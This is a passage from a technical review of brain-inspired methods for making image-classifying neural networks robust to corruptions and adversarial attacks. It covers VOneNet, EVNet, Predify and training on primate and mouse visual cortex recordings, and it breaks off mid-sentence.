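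The claim that the two approaches complement each other is justified for attacks but barely true for corruptions. On corruptions, EVNet's advantage over ResNet-50 shrank from three points without PRIME to 0.6 with it, while EVNet still lost four points of clean accuracy. The simulated retina and LGN gave no further improvement on corruptions once the network had both PRIME and the V1 block. This is probably because PRIME trains the network to ignore many of the disturbances that the fixed filters remove.

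### Removing parts of EVNet

The EVNet ablations gave surprising results about which biological details matter. Each row averages two training runs with one part removed.

| Part removed | Noise (%) | Weather (%) | All corruptions (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 70.4 |
| P cells | 42.7 | 19.6 | 34.9 | 60.7 |
| M cells | 41.1 | 30.6 | 42.1 | 70.3 |
| Light adaptation | 35.2 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 69.8 |
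| Contrast normalisation | 39.2 | 30.4 | 41.7 | 70.7 |
| Subcortical noise | 39.9 | 32.2 | 41.9 | 72.6 |
| V1 block | 41.2 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 71.6 |

Only the P cells are essential, as expected, since they carry all the colour and most of the fine detail. Light adaptation helps a little, mainly with noise. Contrast normalisation has no measurable effect, even on bad-weather images. In theory, it was the component most likely to help with fog, because it is supposed to restore weak signals. Perhaps the later layers of ResNet-50 already do this, since they also rescale their inputs.

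No variant matches ResNet-50's 36.1% accuracy in bad weather. Internal noise is the most likely cause, since it hurt VOneNet's performance in fog. These ablations cannot confirm that, because whenever the researchers removed the noise from the subcortical block, they increased the noise in the V1 block to compensate.

Removing the V1 block from EVNet slightly improved accuracy on corruptions, from 41.9% to 42.7%, and also improved clean accuracy, but it lowered accuracy against attacks by two points. The simulated retina and LGN are therefore enough to produce EVNet's entire gain on corruptions.

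### Is matching V1 necessary?

This result seems to contradict *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023), which compared two versions of VOneNet that differed only in the distribution of their filter settings. One used the distributions measured in monkeys, and the other spread the settings evenly over the same range. Both had a small ResNet-18 behind the V1 block and no internal noise. The researchers trained each version four times on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures and 200 classes.

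The version with biological settings was 7.85% more accurate on corrupted pictures than a standard ResNet-18, in relative terms. The version with evenly spread settings was 8.72% less accurate than the biological one, making it about as accurate as the standard network or slightly less so. The biological version did better on all fifteen corruptions. Barbulescu and colleagues trace the difference to very small filters that detect very fine detail. These are rare in V1 but common in the even version, where they respond strongly and so greatly affect later layers.

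In the 2020 ablation, too, drawing the settings evenly removed practically all of the benefit. It lowered VOneNet's score on corruptions by only 1.1 points, but the model's whole advantage over ResNet-50 was 1.2 points.

The 2023 result is therefore good evidence that a network starting with a fixed bank of Gabor filters does better with the mixture of filters found in V1 than with an even one. It doesn't show that the V1 mixture is the best possible, since the researchers tried only one alternative. It also doesn't show that a network needs a model of V1, and EVNet without its V1 block is a counterexample to that claim.

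EVNet's ablations also weaken the broader idea that a closer match to V1 makes a model more robust. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to 22 measured properties of V1 neurons, the full EVNet scored 0.826. Removing the P cells raised the score to 0.845 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by seven points. Removing contrast normalisation lowered the score to 0.768 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

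Whether a V1 block adds anything to a simulated retina may depend on the images and the network. Piper, Oliveira and Marques tested an earlier version of EVNet in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) and found that combining the two helped more than using either alone. On Tiny ImageNet, the relative gain in accuracy on corrupted images was 12.7% for a ResNet-18 with the retina model, 10.3% with the V1 block and 18.1% with both. With VGG-16, the gains were 13.7%, 2.8% and 20.7%. The later ImageNet result disagrees with this, which is a reason not to generalise from Tiny ImageNet. The 2023 study has the same limitation.

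In both studies that used small images, the front ends improved accuracy in every family of corruptions, including weather. The 2023 networks had no internal noise, which fits the explanation that such noise causes the losses in fog. A front end designed only for common corruptions should probably leave the noise out.

### Other fixed or circuit-inspired layers

Researchers have borrowed several other mechanisms from the retina and V1. The evidence for them is harder to compare because the tasks and controls differ.

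Push-pull inhibition subtracts from a filter's response the response of an opposite filter, one that responds to dark where the first responds to light. Piper and colleagues credit earlier networks by Strisciuglio and colleagues and by Bennabhaktula and colleagues with gains in robustness from this mechanism. They left it out of EVNet for a mathematical reason. If the two filters are exact mirror images with responses x and −x, and each passes on only positive values, the difference is

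max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) = x,

which is the original response. Push-pull inhibition can therefore make a difference only if the two filters are not exact opposites, for example because one is larger. EVNet's ablations provide no estimate of how much such a mismatch would help.

EVNet's contrast normalisation is one form of divisive normalisation, and removing it changed accuracy on corruptions by only 0.2 points. Cirincione and colleagues (2022) instead put divisive normalisation into the V1 block, which Piper and colleagues cite as further improving robustness to corruptions. Both results can be true, since normalisation may be more useful after the Gabor filters than before them.

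Sparse contrast coding keeps only the parts of a picture that differ from their surroundings. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, first convert the picture to greyscale or colour contrasts, or leave its colours unchanged. They then blur the result five times in succession and subtract the average of the five blurred versions from the unblurred one. An optional last step sets the weakest values to zero. Networks trained on the contrast pictures still worked well when this step removed 60% to 70% of the values, which could save power in a camera.

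Their main test was segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained five networks on clear daytime scenes and tested them at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. The last column shows the best of the three colour treatments.

| Segmentation network | Ordinary pictures | Contrast pictures |
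|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| UPerNet | 25.7 | 29.2 |
| SegFormer | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| Mask2Former | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| InternImage-Huge | 72.0 | 68.4 |

Three networks improved and two got worse. Stracke and colleagues write that contrast pictures help across architectures in fog and snow, but in their results only two of the five networks improved in fog. A control also weakens the biological explanation. At night, plain greyscale pictures did better than greyscale with the contrast step for every architecture except DeepLabv3+. In fog, a small DeepLabv3+ also did better with plain greyscale, scoring 47.2, against 44.9 with the contrast step and 36.1 with colour pictures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing colour, which changes a great deal between day and night.

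The researchers also ran a smaller classification test with a ConvNeXt-Tiny network on the small pictures of CIFAR-100. Contrast coding helped with most corruptions. Without data augmentation, the exceptions included impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. With CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, it also helped with impulse noise and pixelation.

Gap junctions are electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulate one light-sensitive cell per pixel. The voltage V of cell i changes according to

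C · dVᵢ/dt = −g₀(Vᵢ − E) + g Σ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ,

where C is the cell's electrical capacity, E its resting voltage, g₀ the leak through its membrane, g the strength of the junctions, and Iᵢ the current that light produces. The sum runs over neighbouring cells and pulls each voltage towards theirs, so a single pixel that differs from its surroundings loses much of its effect. After 300 simulated milliseconds, the strongest voltage that each cell reached becomes the input to an ordinary CNN.

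Under a strong adversarial attack, a ResNet-50 with this gap-junction filter classified 47.5% of images correctly, compared with about 10% when the preprocessing was JPEG compression or a reduced number of brightness levels. But Yue and colleagues report that the advantage disappears if the training signal can pass back through the filter. Attackers use the same kind of signal to calculate their alterations, so the filter may be obstructing that calculation without making the classifier more robust. The VOneNet tests were stricter here, because the attacks could work back through the V1 block to the pixels. An ordinary blur of similar strength would be a good control for the gap-junction filter. VOneNet also shows that resistance to attacks is weak evidence of how a model handles noise or fog.

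### Would a front end help a large, web-trained model?

The VOneNet and EVNet experiments do not address this question, because every network in them was trained only on ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet. The closest available evidence comes from InternImage-Huge, the largest and most accurate network that Stracke and colleagues tested. Contrast coding lowered its score by 3.6 points. However, this is one network on a different task, and size may not be the reason for the drop, since the much weaker SegFormer also lost accuracy.

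The PRIME results suggest that a large model would gain little from EVNet's front end on common corruptions. Training on more varied pictures removed most of EVNet's advantage, and web collections are far more varied than ImageNet. Large DINOv2-style networks, among the best web-trained models, already reach roughly 76% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 53.2% for EVNet with PRIME.

Heavy noise is the most promising exception, because it still causes errors in large models and these front ends help most with it. A fair test would put a noise-free version of the retina and LGN block in front of a CLIP or DINOv2 network and train it further on the same images as an unmodified copy. A third copy with ordinary blur in place of the biological filters would show whether the biological details matter. The later layers have to adapt to the new input, so the extra training would need to be long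 enough to restore accuracy on clean images before the three networks are compared on noisy ones.

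## Predify and other networks with feedback

Signals in VOneNet and EVNet travel only forward. In the brain, signals also travel sideways within an area and back to earlier areas, so activity can pass through the same circuit several times. Networks with such loops are called recurrent. Feedback could let a first guess about a noisy or half-hidden object help earlier layers interpret their input. Recordings from monkeys and people make this plausible for difficult pictures, but networks with feedback have so far shown only modest gains on common corruptions, with the clearest gains on noise.

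### Pictures that monkeys solve late

Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits*, looked for pictures that might need more than one forward pass. They showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object to 88 people and two monkeys. Some objects stood against cluttered backgrounds, and others were partly hidden, deformed or missing parts. Viewers saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, then chose between two objects. AlexNet did the same task, with a linear classifier applied to its second-to-last layer.

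The researchers measured accuracy with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as errors become rarer. The monkeys scored at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" pictures and within 0.4 of it on 149 "control" pictures.

They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex and trained linear classifiers on the activity in each 10-millisecond window. The median time at which the classifiers matched the monkeys' accuracy on each picture was 115 milliseconds for control pictures and 145 for challenge pictures. Signals from both kinds of picture reached IT at the same time, so a slow start doesn't explain the delay. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after the researchers equalised brightness, contrast and similar properties. AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT's early responses, but less than 20% in the late ones.

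In another test, a mask appeared immediately after the object to limit recurrent processing. The mask harmed recognition of the challenge pictures more than recognition of the other pictures when the object had appeared for 34 to 167 milliseconds, but not when it had appeared for 267 milliseconds.

A delay could have causes other than feedback, so direct interference with the brain is stronger evidence. *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, from Neuroscience News, summarises a later experiment in which Kar and DiCarlo temporarily inactivated part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. This impaired object recognition, especially for pictures in which IT identifies the object late.

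None of this evidence is specifically about fog or camera noise. Kar and colleagues chose the challenge pictures because AlexNet failed on them, and properties such as object size and occlusion only weakly predicted how late the object in a picture could be identified from activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

### Recognising an object from a few fragments

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, studied pictures in which only random parts of an object are visible. The 325 objects belonged to five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 21 participants were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible. Showing a noise mask after the picture greatly reduced these scores, but it affected recognition of whole objects only at the shortest exposures.

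In recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, responses to partial objects came later than responses to whole ones. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reports a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds across many studies. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, masking also tended to impair recognition more for pictures with longer delays, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.37).

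AlexNet and several deeper CNNs did worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. Tang and colleagues then connected all 4,096 units in one late layer of AlexNet to each other, forming a Hopfield network. They set the connections so that the activity pattern for each whole object was stable. A fragment of a chair starts the layer in a different pattern, and over many steps the activity moves towards the pattern for a whole chair. This raised accuracy significantly, to 57%. Feeding in the mask after only two steps reduced accuracy to 37%, similar to the way masking reduces people's accuracy.

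The added connections stored the whole objects in advance, but familiarity with the objects probably doesn't fully explain the recurrent network's advantage, because fine-tuning AlexNet on all 325 whole objects didn't help it with the fragments. The connections run within one layer, so the result supports recurrence in general more than feedback from later layers.

### How Predify works

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added feedback between the layers of two CNNs already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Their method, Predify, follows the theory of predictive coding, in which each brain area predicts the activity of the area below and uses its prediction errors to correct itself. They divided VGG16 into five stages and EfficientNet-B0 into eight, left the forward weights unchanged, and trained new feedback layers to reconstruct each stage's activity from that of the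 stage above, using clean pictures and no labels.

Let eₙ be the activity of stage n, with e₀ the picture itself, and let dₙ be the prediction of eₙ that comes from the stage above. The network first makes an ordinary forward pass. It then updates every stage repeatedly:

eₙ(t+1) = β · F(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λ · dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ(t) − α · ∇εₙ₋₁(t).

Here F is the ordinary forward computation, and εₙ₋₁ is the mean squared difference between the activity of the stage below and stage n's prediction of it. The gradient ∇εₙ₋₁ gives the direction in which a change to eₙ would increase that error fastest. The four terms do the following:

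- The forward term (β = 0.8 in the first experiments) reads the input from the stage below again.
- The feedback term (λ = 0.1) pulls the stage towards what the stage above predicts.
- The memory term keeps part of the stage's previous activity, here a tenth.
- The error-correction term (α = 0.01) adjusts the stage so that it predicts the stage below more accurately.

A small made-up network shows how they interact. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a banana both have the value 6, and noise changes them to 9 and 3. Stage 1 has two units, each of which copies one pixel and predicts that the pixel equals the unit's own value. Stage 2 has one unit, which averages the two stage 1 units and predicts that both equal the average.

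1. In the forward pass, stage 1 takes the values 9 and 3. Stage 2 takes the value 6 and so predicts 6 and 6.
2. At the first step, the first unit becomes 0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.7, and the second becomes 3.3. Error correction adds nothing yet, because stage 1 has matched the pixels exactly. Stage 2 stays at 6.
3. At the second step, the first three terms give 8.67 and 3.33. Stage 1 now differs from the pixels by 0.3, so error correction pushes each unit back towards its noisy value, but only by 0.003.

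The feedback has removed about 11% of the noise, and further steps would change almost nothing, because each update still takes four-fifths of its value from the noisy picture. In a real network, corrections at several stages can add up, but with these settings the forward signal still dominates.

### Predify on noise and on ImageNet-C

Before any feedback steps, each network is identical to its ordinary version, so the ordinary version is the baseline. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet validation images with added Gaussian noise, before feedback and after 15 steps.

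| Noise (standard deviation) | VGG16, before (%) | VGG16, after (%) | EfficientNet-B0, before (%) | EfficientNet-B0, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.50 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.00 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

VGG16 gained between 1.5 and 3 points on noisy pictures and lost almost no accuracy on clean ones. EfficientNet-B0 gained 6.6 points under the heaviest noise, but it lost accuracy on clean pictures and under the mildest noise in the table. Choksi and colleagues write that both networks improved progressively in noise, but EfficientNet-B0 did not improve under the mildest noise.

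The Predify paper attributes the improvement at least partly to a cleaning effect, in which each step moves the network's activity towards what the clean picture would have produced. It reports such movement in every stage of both networks, but the movement was small in the reconstructed picture. At a noise level of 1.00, the reconstruction error fell by 6% in VGG16 and by less than 1% in EfficientNet-B0, the network whose accuracy rose more. If cleaning explains the gain in EfficientNet-B0, it must happen mostly in the later stages.

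Choksi and colleagues tested both networks on all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. With the settings above, both made fewer errors on the four kinds of noise, but their mCE did not improve. The mCE of both networks fell after the researchers tuned the strengths of the terms on pictures with Gaussian noise. Feedback can therefore help on average across a range of corruptions, not just noise, but the tuning used one of the test corruptions, and the paper gives exact accuracies only for Gaussian noise. The same feedback process also lowered the mCE of an EfficientNet-B0 already trained to be robust, so the benefits of the two methods can add up.

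Feedback was harder to tune for ResNets. When the researchers tuned the settings separately for each type of noise, feedback always helped, but they struggled to find one combination that worked for all types. This is a serious practical limitation because people using a classifier don't know in advance which corruption its images will have.

### Feedback that starts from a guess

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, let the network's answer shape the feedback. Their network, CNN-F, first classifies the picture. It then works backwards from its scores for the classes, and from a record of which units were active, to generate the early features that such an object should produce. If h is the current estimate of those features and g the generated version, the update is

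h(t+1) = h(t) + η · (g(t+1) − h(t)).

With η = 0.1, a feature value of 10 becomes 9.6 if the generated value is 6. The network then classifies the revised features, and the cycle repeats until the generated values match the features or the network reaches its step limit.

CNN-F can move further from the damaged picture than Predify, because it revises the features it classifies from, while Predify returns to the damaged picture at every step. Moving further could help if the first guess is roughly right, but a wrong guess might reinforce itself. Huang and colleagues also train CNN-F's forward and feedback computations together, both to classify and to reconstruct.

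The CNN-F paper tests robustness only against adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary CNN with adversarial training had 42.3% accuracy under the most damaging attack, and a CNN-F with two rounds of feedback had 48.9%. Both had about 79% accuracy on clean images. The paper shows examples of restored blurry and noisy pictures but doesn't measure accuracy on common corruptions.

### Feedback or simply more computation?

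Predify runs fifteen extra steps, so it uses far more computation than the single forward pass it is compared with. Choksi and colleagues did not compare it with a deeper feedforward network or with one that used the same amount of computation. These comparisons matter because, as Tang and colleagues point out, adding a layer for each step turns a recurrent network with a fixed number of steps into a feedforward one.

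The monkey recordings also suggest that depth can replace some recurrence. Kar and colleagues found that CNNs with more than 20 layers, such as ResNet-50, failed on fewer pictures than AlexNet and predicted late IT responses better. So did CORnet, a shallower recurrent network. The brain may use recurrence to get the effect of many layers from a few areas. An artificial network can have more layers instead, and the feedforward EVA-G already outscores people on LAION-C.

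An unfair baseline can make feedback appear to help. Choksi and colleagues re-ran a 2018 predictive-coding network by Wen and colleagues on the small images of CIFAR-100. The feedforward baseline had originally scored about 60%, and the recurrent version more than 70%. Small changes to the learning rate raised the baseline to 70%, and adding a normalisation step raised it to 72%, level with the recurrent network. The same step did not improve the recurrent version by a comparable amount.

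*Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) comes closest to a fair test of whether reusing a layer helps more than adding depth. Its recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly, beat a ResNet with six times as many weights on most of the 15 corruptions in small-picture versions of ImageNet-C. A network with 24 repetitions also outperformed a feedforward network of equivalent depth. This is evidence that reusing a layer can help more than depth alone, and on corruptions other than noise. But the pictures were tiny, and repeating a layer is different from sending predictions back from later layers.

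*Deep Feedback Models* (2025) compares networks with and without feedback on noisy ImageNet pictures. The feedback model scored 41.8% on clean pictures and the feedforward one 36.3%. Under the heaviest noise, the scores were 27.8% and 26.0%. Noise harmed the feedback model more, shrinking its lead from 5.5 points to 1.8. The paper interprets the lead at every noise level as stronger robustness, but it comes from better recognition overall.

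Even where Predify's gains are clearest, the Gaussian-noise training of Rusak and colleagues is a simpler alternative that adds no computation when the network is in use.

### A network with a fly's wiring

A more literal way to borrow the brain's circuits is to copy its connectome, the map of connections between neurons. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested FlyNet, a recurrent model of the fruit fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixes the wiring, and training on motion detection sets only 734 free values. The model had to judge from computer-generated video whether an approaching object would hit the viewer, so the results concern motion rather than naming objects in photographs.

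The most informative controls were two recurrent networks with the same kind of dynamics as FlyNet but without the fly's detailed wiring. One had five times as many connections as FlyNet, and the researchers pruned the other to match FlyNet's number. Both were more robust than FlyNet under almost every disturbance, though the differences were small for common video corruptions such as noise, flicker and fog. FlyNet used about a quarter of the computation of the larger control, but the pruned control used equally little, so the reduction seems to come from having few connections, not their exact pattern. The pruned network also had about 1.5 million trainable values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring.

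The same study varied recurrence in RAFT, an artificial network that estimates motion and refines its estimate in repeated rounds. RAFT handled noise and flicker better with 12 rounds than with one or six, but it handled fog and jitter in the object's motion worse. In versions of RAFT that received the same coarse input as FlyNet, extra rounds had little or no consistent effect. An ordinary CNN, which has no recurrence, became more robust to all the common video corruptions when it received five or ten frames instead of two. The researchers trained only one copy of each network, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

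## Training networks on brain recordings and human judgements

VOneNet copies the filters of V1 and FlyNet copies a fly's wiring, so both depend on choosing the right details to copy. Researchers can avoid that choice by training an ordinary network to respond to pictures as a brain does, or to compare them as people do. Training on recordings from mouse and monkey V1 has made small networks more robust to noise and some other corruptions. Most of the later work, which uses recordings from higher visual areas, tests only adversarial attacks, so it provides little evidence about fog, blur or camera noise.

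### Learning from mouse V1 which pictures are alike

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, did not try to match single units to single neurons. They matched a pattern of similarities. If two photographs produce similar activity in a mouse's V1, they should also produce similar activity in the classifier. The method has four steps:

1. **Recording.** Awake mice looked at 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each, while a microscope recorded about 8,000 V1 neurons at once. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times, which showed how reliably each neuron responds.
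2. **Denoising.** The researchers trained a small CNN to predict every neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. They then used the predictions in place of the recordings.
3. **Comparing.** For each photograph i, they listed the predicted responses, gave reliable neurons more weight, subtracted the average response to all photographs and scaled the list to length 1. The similarity of photographs i and j is the product of their two lists, S = eᵢ · eⱼ, which runs from −1 to 1.
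4. **Training.** A ResNet-18 learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. Between batches of these, it received pairs of the photographs that the mice had seen, and training penalised it when its own similarities differed from those of the cortex.

The denoising matters because neurons' responses vary so much. Similarities calculated from single presentations had a correlation of 0.39 with those from repeated presentations, compared with 0.73 for similarities from the predictive model.

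For one pair of photographs, the full loss is

L = L_task + α · [arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²,

where L_task is the usual classification error and α, set to 20 in the main experiments, is the weight of the penalty. The function arctanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so a difference between 0.8 and 0.9 counts for more than one between 0.1 and 0.2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three photographs show a fence, a row of tree trunks and a bush:

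| Pair | Similarity in mouse V1 | Similarity in the classifier | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and trunks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Fence and bush | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Trunks and bush | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Training then adjusts the classifier's filters so that the fence and the trunks produce more similar activity, and the fence and the bush less similar activity. It sets no target for the trunks and the bush. This requires no labels for the three photographs. Training also determined which of five layers to match, usually an early one.

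When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images, the network trained with mouse data kept about 50% accuracy at the highest noise level, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images. A ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

Two controls also improved robustness to noise, though less. One used shuffled mouse similarities, and the other used similarities from a layer of VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having any extra similarity target. Similarities from the raw recordings did not produce the same improvement as those denoised by another small CNN, so the classifier learned from mouse cortex only through that CNN.

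Gaussian noise was the only common corruption in these experiments. A natural baseline would have been a network trained on pictures with added noise, a method that Rusak and colleagues later showed to be effective on ImageNet-C.

The researchers tested adversarial attacks separately. For each network they searched for the smallest alteration that changes its answer, so higher values in this table are better:

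| Extra training target | Largest change to any pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled data account for about half of the improvement on both measures. Adversarial training reaches 0.029 on the first measure, more than eight times the value for mouse data. However, Li and colleagues point out that it protects less well against kinds of alteration it was not designed for.

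### Fourteen corruptions and monkey V1

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, ran a broader test with an animal whose eyesight is closer to ours. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed about 24,000 greyscale ImageNet photographs. They then trained a VGG-19 to do two jobs with the same early layers. The later layers classified pictures from Tiny ImageNet, while a separate output predicted how many spikes each neuron would fire. The combined loss is

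L = L_class / σ_c² + L_neural / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n,

where L_class and L_neural are the errors on the two jobs. Training also sets σ_c and σ_n. A larger σ gives its job less weight, and the logarithms stop both values from growing without limit.

As in the mouse study, the neural responses came from a predictive model, so the researchers had responses to all 100,000 training pictures, including those that no monkey had seen.

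The tests covered 14 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, leaving out frosted glass. For each corruption, Safarani and colleagues divided the network's accuracy by that of an ordinary VGG-19, then averaged the 14 ratios. A score of 118% means, for example, that if the ordinary VGG-19 has 20% accuracy on a typical corruption, the network has about 23.6%.

| Neural training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Robustness score (%) |
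|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 100 |
| Recorded responses | – | 109 |
| Predicted responses | 46.3 | 118 |
| Predicted responses, shuffled between pictures | 44.7 | 98 |

The shuffled control is more convincing here than in the mouse study, because shuffling removed the whole benefit. The network must have learned something from how V1 responds to particular pictures. It improved on nine of the 14 corruptions, spread over noise, blur and digital damage, but on none of the weather corruptions, which VOneNet also handles badly.

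The cost was three points of clean accuracy. The noise training of Rusak and colleagues cost a ResNet-50 almost none, though on different pictures.

Another experiment in the same paper helps to explain how training on brain data could make a network more robust. Safarani and colleagues first made a robust network by training its early layers on the test corruptions. They recorded how this network responded to clean pictures, then trained a new network on those responses instead of the monkey's. The new network never saw a corrupted picture, yet in most cases it became nearly as robust as the first. Responses to clean pictures can therefore carry robustness from one system to another, even when they don't come from a brain.

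### Real, shuffled and random data

Some of the benefit of neural data does not depend on what the neurons respond to. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) trained CORNet-Z, a small CNN, to classify CIFAR-100 pictures. They used a similarity penalty much like the one in the mouse study, with recordings from 392 V1 neurons in anaesthetised monkeys. The monkey data slightly improved the network's accuracy on clean images. Shuffled data helped almost as much, and random numbers with the same mean and spread as the neural responses also helped, though less.

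They also tested label noise, where some training pictures carry the wrong label. This differs from image corruption because the pictures themselves are undamaged. With 10% of the labels wrong, networks trained on monkey data were more accurate than ordinary ones, but so were networks trained on random data with matching statistics.

The statistics of the random data may explain this. If two long lists of numbers are drawn at random from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their similarity is about μ² / (μ² + σ²). With the monkey statistics (μ = 0.495, σ = 0.582), this is 0.42 for every pair of pictures, so the penalty trains the network only to keep different pictures moderately far apart. A second random set had a mean of 5, which gives a similarity of 0.99 and pushes the network to treat all pictures as nearly identical. Networks trained on this set did worse than those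 trained on random data that matched the monkey statistics. Federer and colleagues also found that monkey data made the activity of early units more varied, and suggest that this is part of the explanation.

Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used the same recordings but a more flexible method of matching the network to the brain. The method finds combinations of units and combinations of neurons that vary together, so it can ignore unreliable neurons and parts of the network that have no counterpart in the recordings. CORNet-Z's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%. A network trained on shuffled data came within 0.4 points of the higher figure, but the network trained on real data was more accurate under moderate adversarial attacks. With a ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose by at most half a point, from 68.1% to 68.6%.

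These results are consistent if training on neural data has two separate effects. The first is better ordinary accuracy in small networks that have room for improvement, which shuffled or random data can also produce. The second is robustness, which depends more on pairing each picture with the response it evoked, as the monkey study of 14 corruptions and the attacks by Pirlot and colleagues both indicate. A study that reports only clean accuracy or results with label noise is therefore weak evidence that brain data make a network robust to damaged pictures.

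### Higher visual areas, tested with attacks

Recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT) might be better training data than recordings from V1, because IT separates objects while V1 responds to edges. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, report that aligning a network with macaque IT made its behaviour more like people's and improved its resistance to adversarial attacks. Federer and colleagues had earlier tried V4 and IT data with CORNet-Z and got lower accuracy on clean images than without that data, but they caution that they may not have found the right settings.

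Shao, Ma and colleagues at the University of Illinois compared seven areas of the human visual cortex in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024). They used brain scans of a person who had viewed nearly 10,000 photographs. For each area, they trained a network to predict the scan from the picture. They then trained seven ResNet-18 classifiers on 50 ImageNet classes. Each classifier had a second output that had to reproduce the predicted activity of one area. The loss was the classification error plus a multiple of the squared difference between this second output and the predicted activity.

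All seven classifiers resisted attacks better than the controls, and areas further along the pathway gave more protection. V1 and V2 helped least, V4 helped more, and TO, an area at the border of the temporal and occipital lobes, helped most. This order was the same under several kinds of attack, and similar with scans from three other people. Networks trained with random targets, or with brain activity from the wrong picture, did about as badly as an ordinary network.

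The ranking of the brain areas is hard to interpret. TO came first, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it also had the cleanest scanner signal and the most accurate predictions, so its lead may have technical causes. The result is unexpected because TO is known mainly for its sensitivity to motion, and the images were still. The scores are also relative, since the researchers divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean pictures.

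In 2026 the group tested a popular explanation for the benefit, that brain data might simply make networks rely on coarser patterns, which an attack changes less easily than fine detail. Researchers describe coarseness by spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles that fit across the picture. Other work had found that people recognise objects mainly from a middle band of frequencies, here 28 to 56 cycles per picture, which vision scientists call the human channel.

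*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) first measured which frequencies each network depends on. Networks trained on higher brain areas relied more on the human channel and on the coarsest patterns, below 3.5 cycles. Across the guided and control networks, resistance to attacks had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the human channel and 0.87 with reliance on the coarsest patterns.

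The researchers then produced the same preferences without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the positions of all patterns outside a chosen band, so only that band remained useful.

- Networks that learned to rely on the human channel became less resistant to attacks than ordinary ones, and a stronger preference made them worse.
- Networks that learned to rely on coarse patterns became slightly more resistant at best, although their preference changed far more than brain training had changed it.
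- Training for both preferences together also lowered resistance.

Neither preference made the networks' internal activity much more like the brain's. Shao and colleagues conclude that brain training changes a network's frequency preferences as a side effect. When they changed the supposed cause directly, the results did not support the explanation that a correlation of 0.98 had suggested. All the Illinois robustness results concern adversarial attacks, so coarse patterns may still matter more for noise or pixelation, which damage fine detail much more.

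### Human judgements of similarity

Researchers have used human judgements to train much larger models. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) starts from the observation that models group dog breeds sensibly but often miss broader relations. For example, one vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they share colours, textures or backgrounds.

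The training data came from THINGS, a collection in which people see pictures of three objects and choose the odd one out. There are too few such answers to retrain a large model directly, so the researchers used a teacher:

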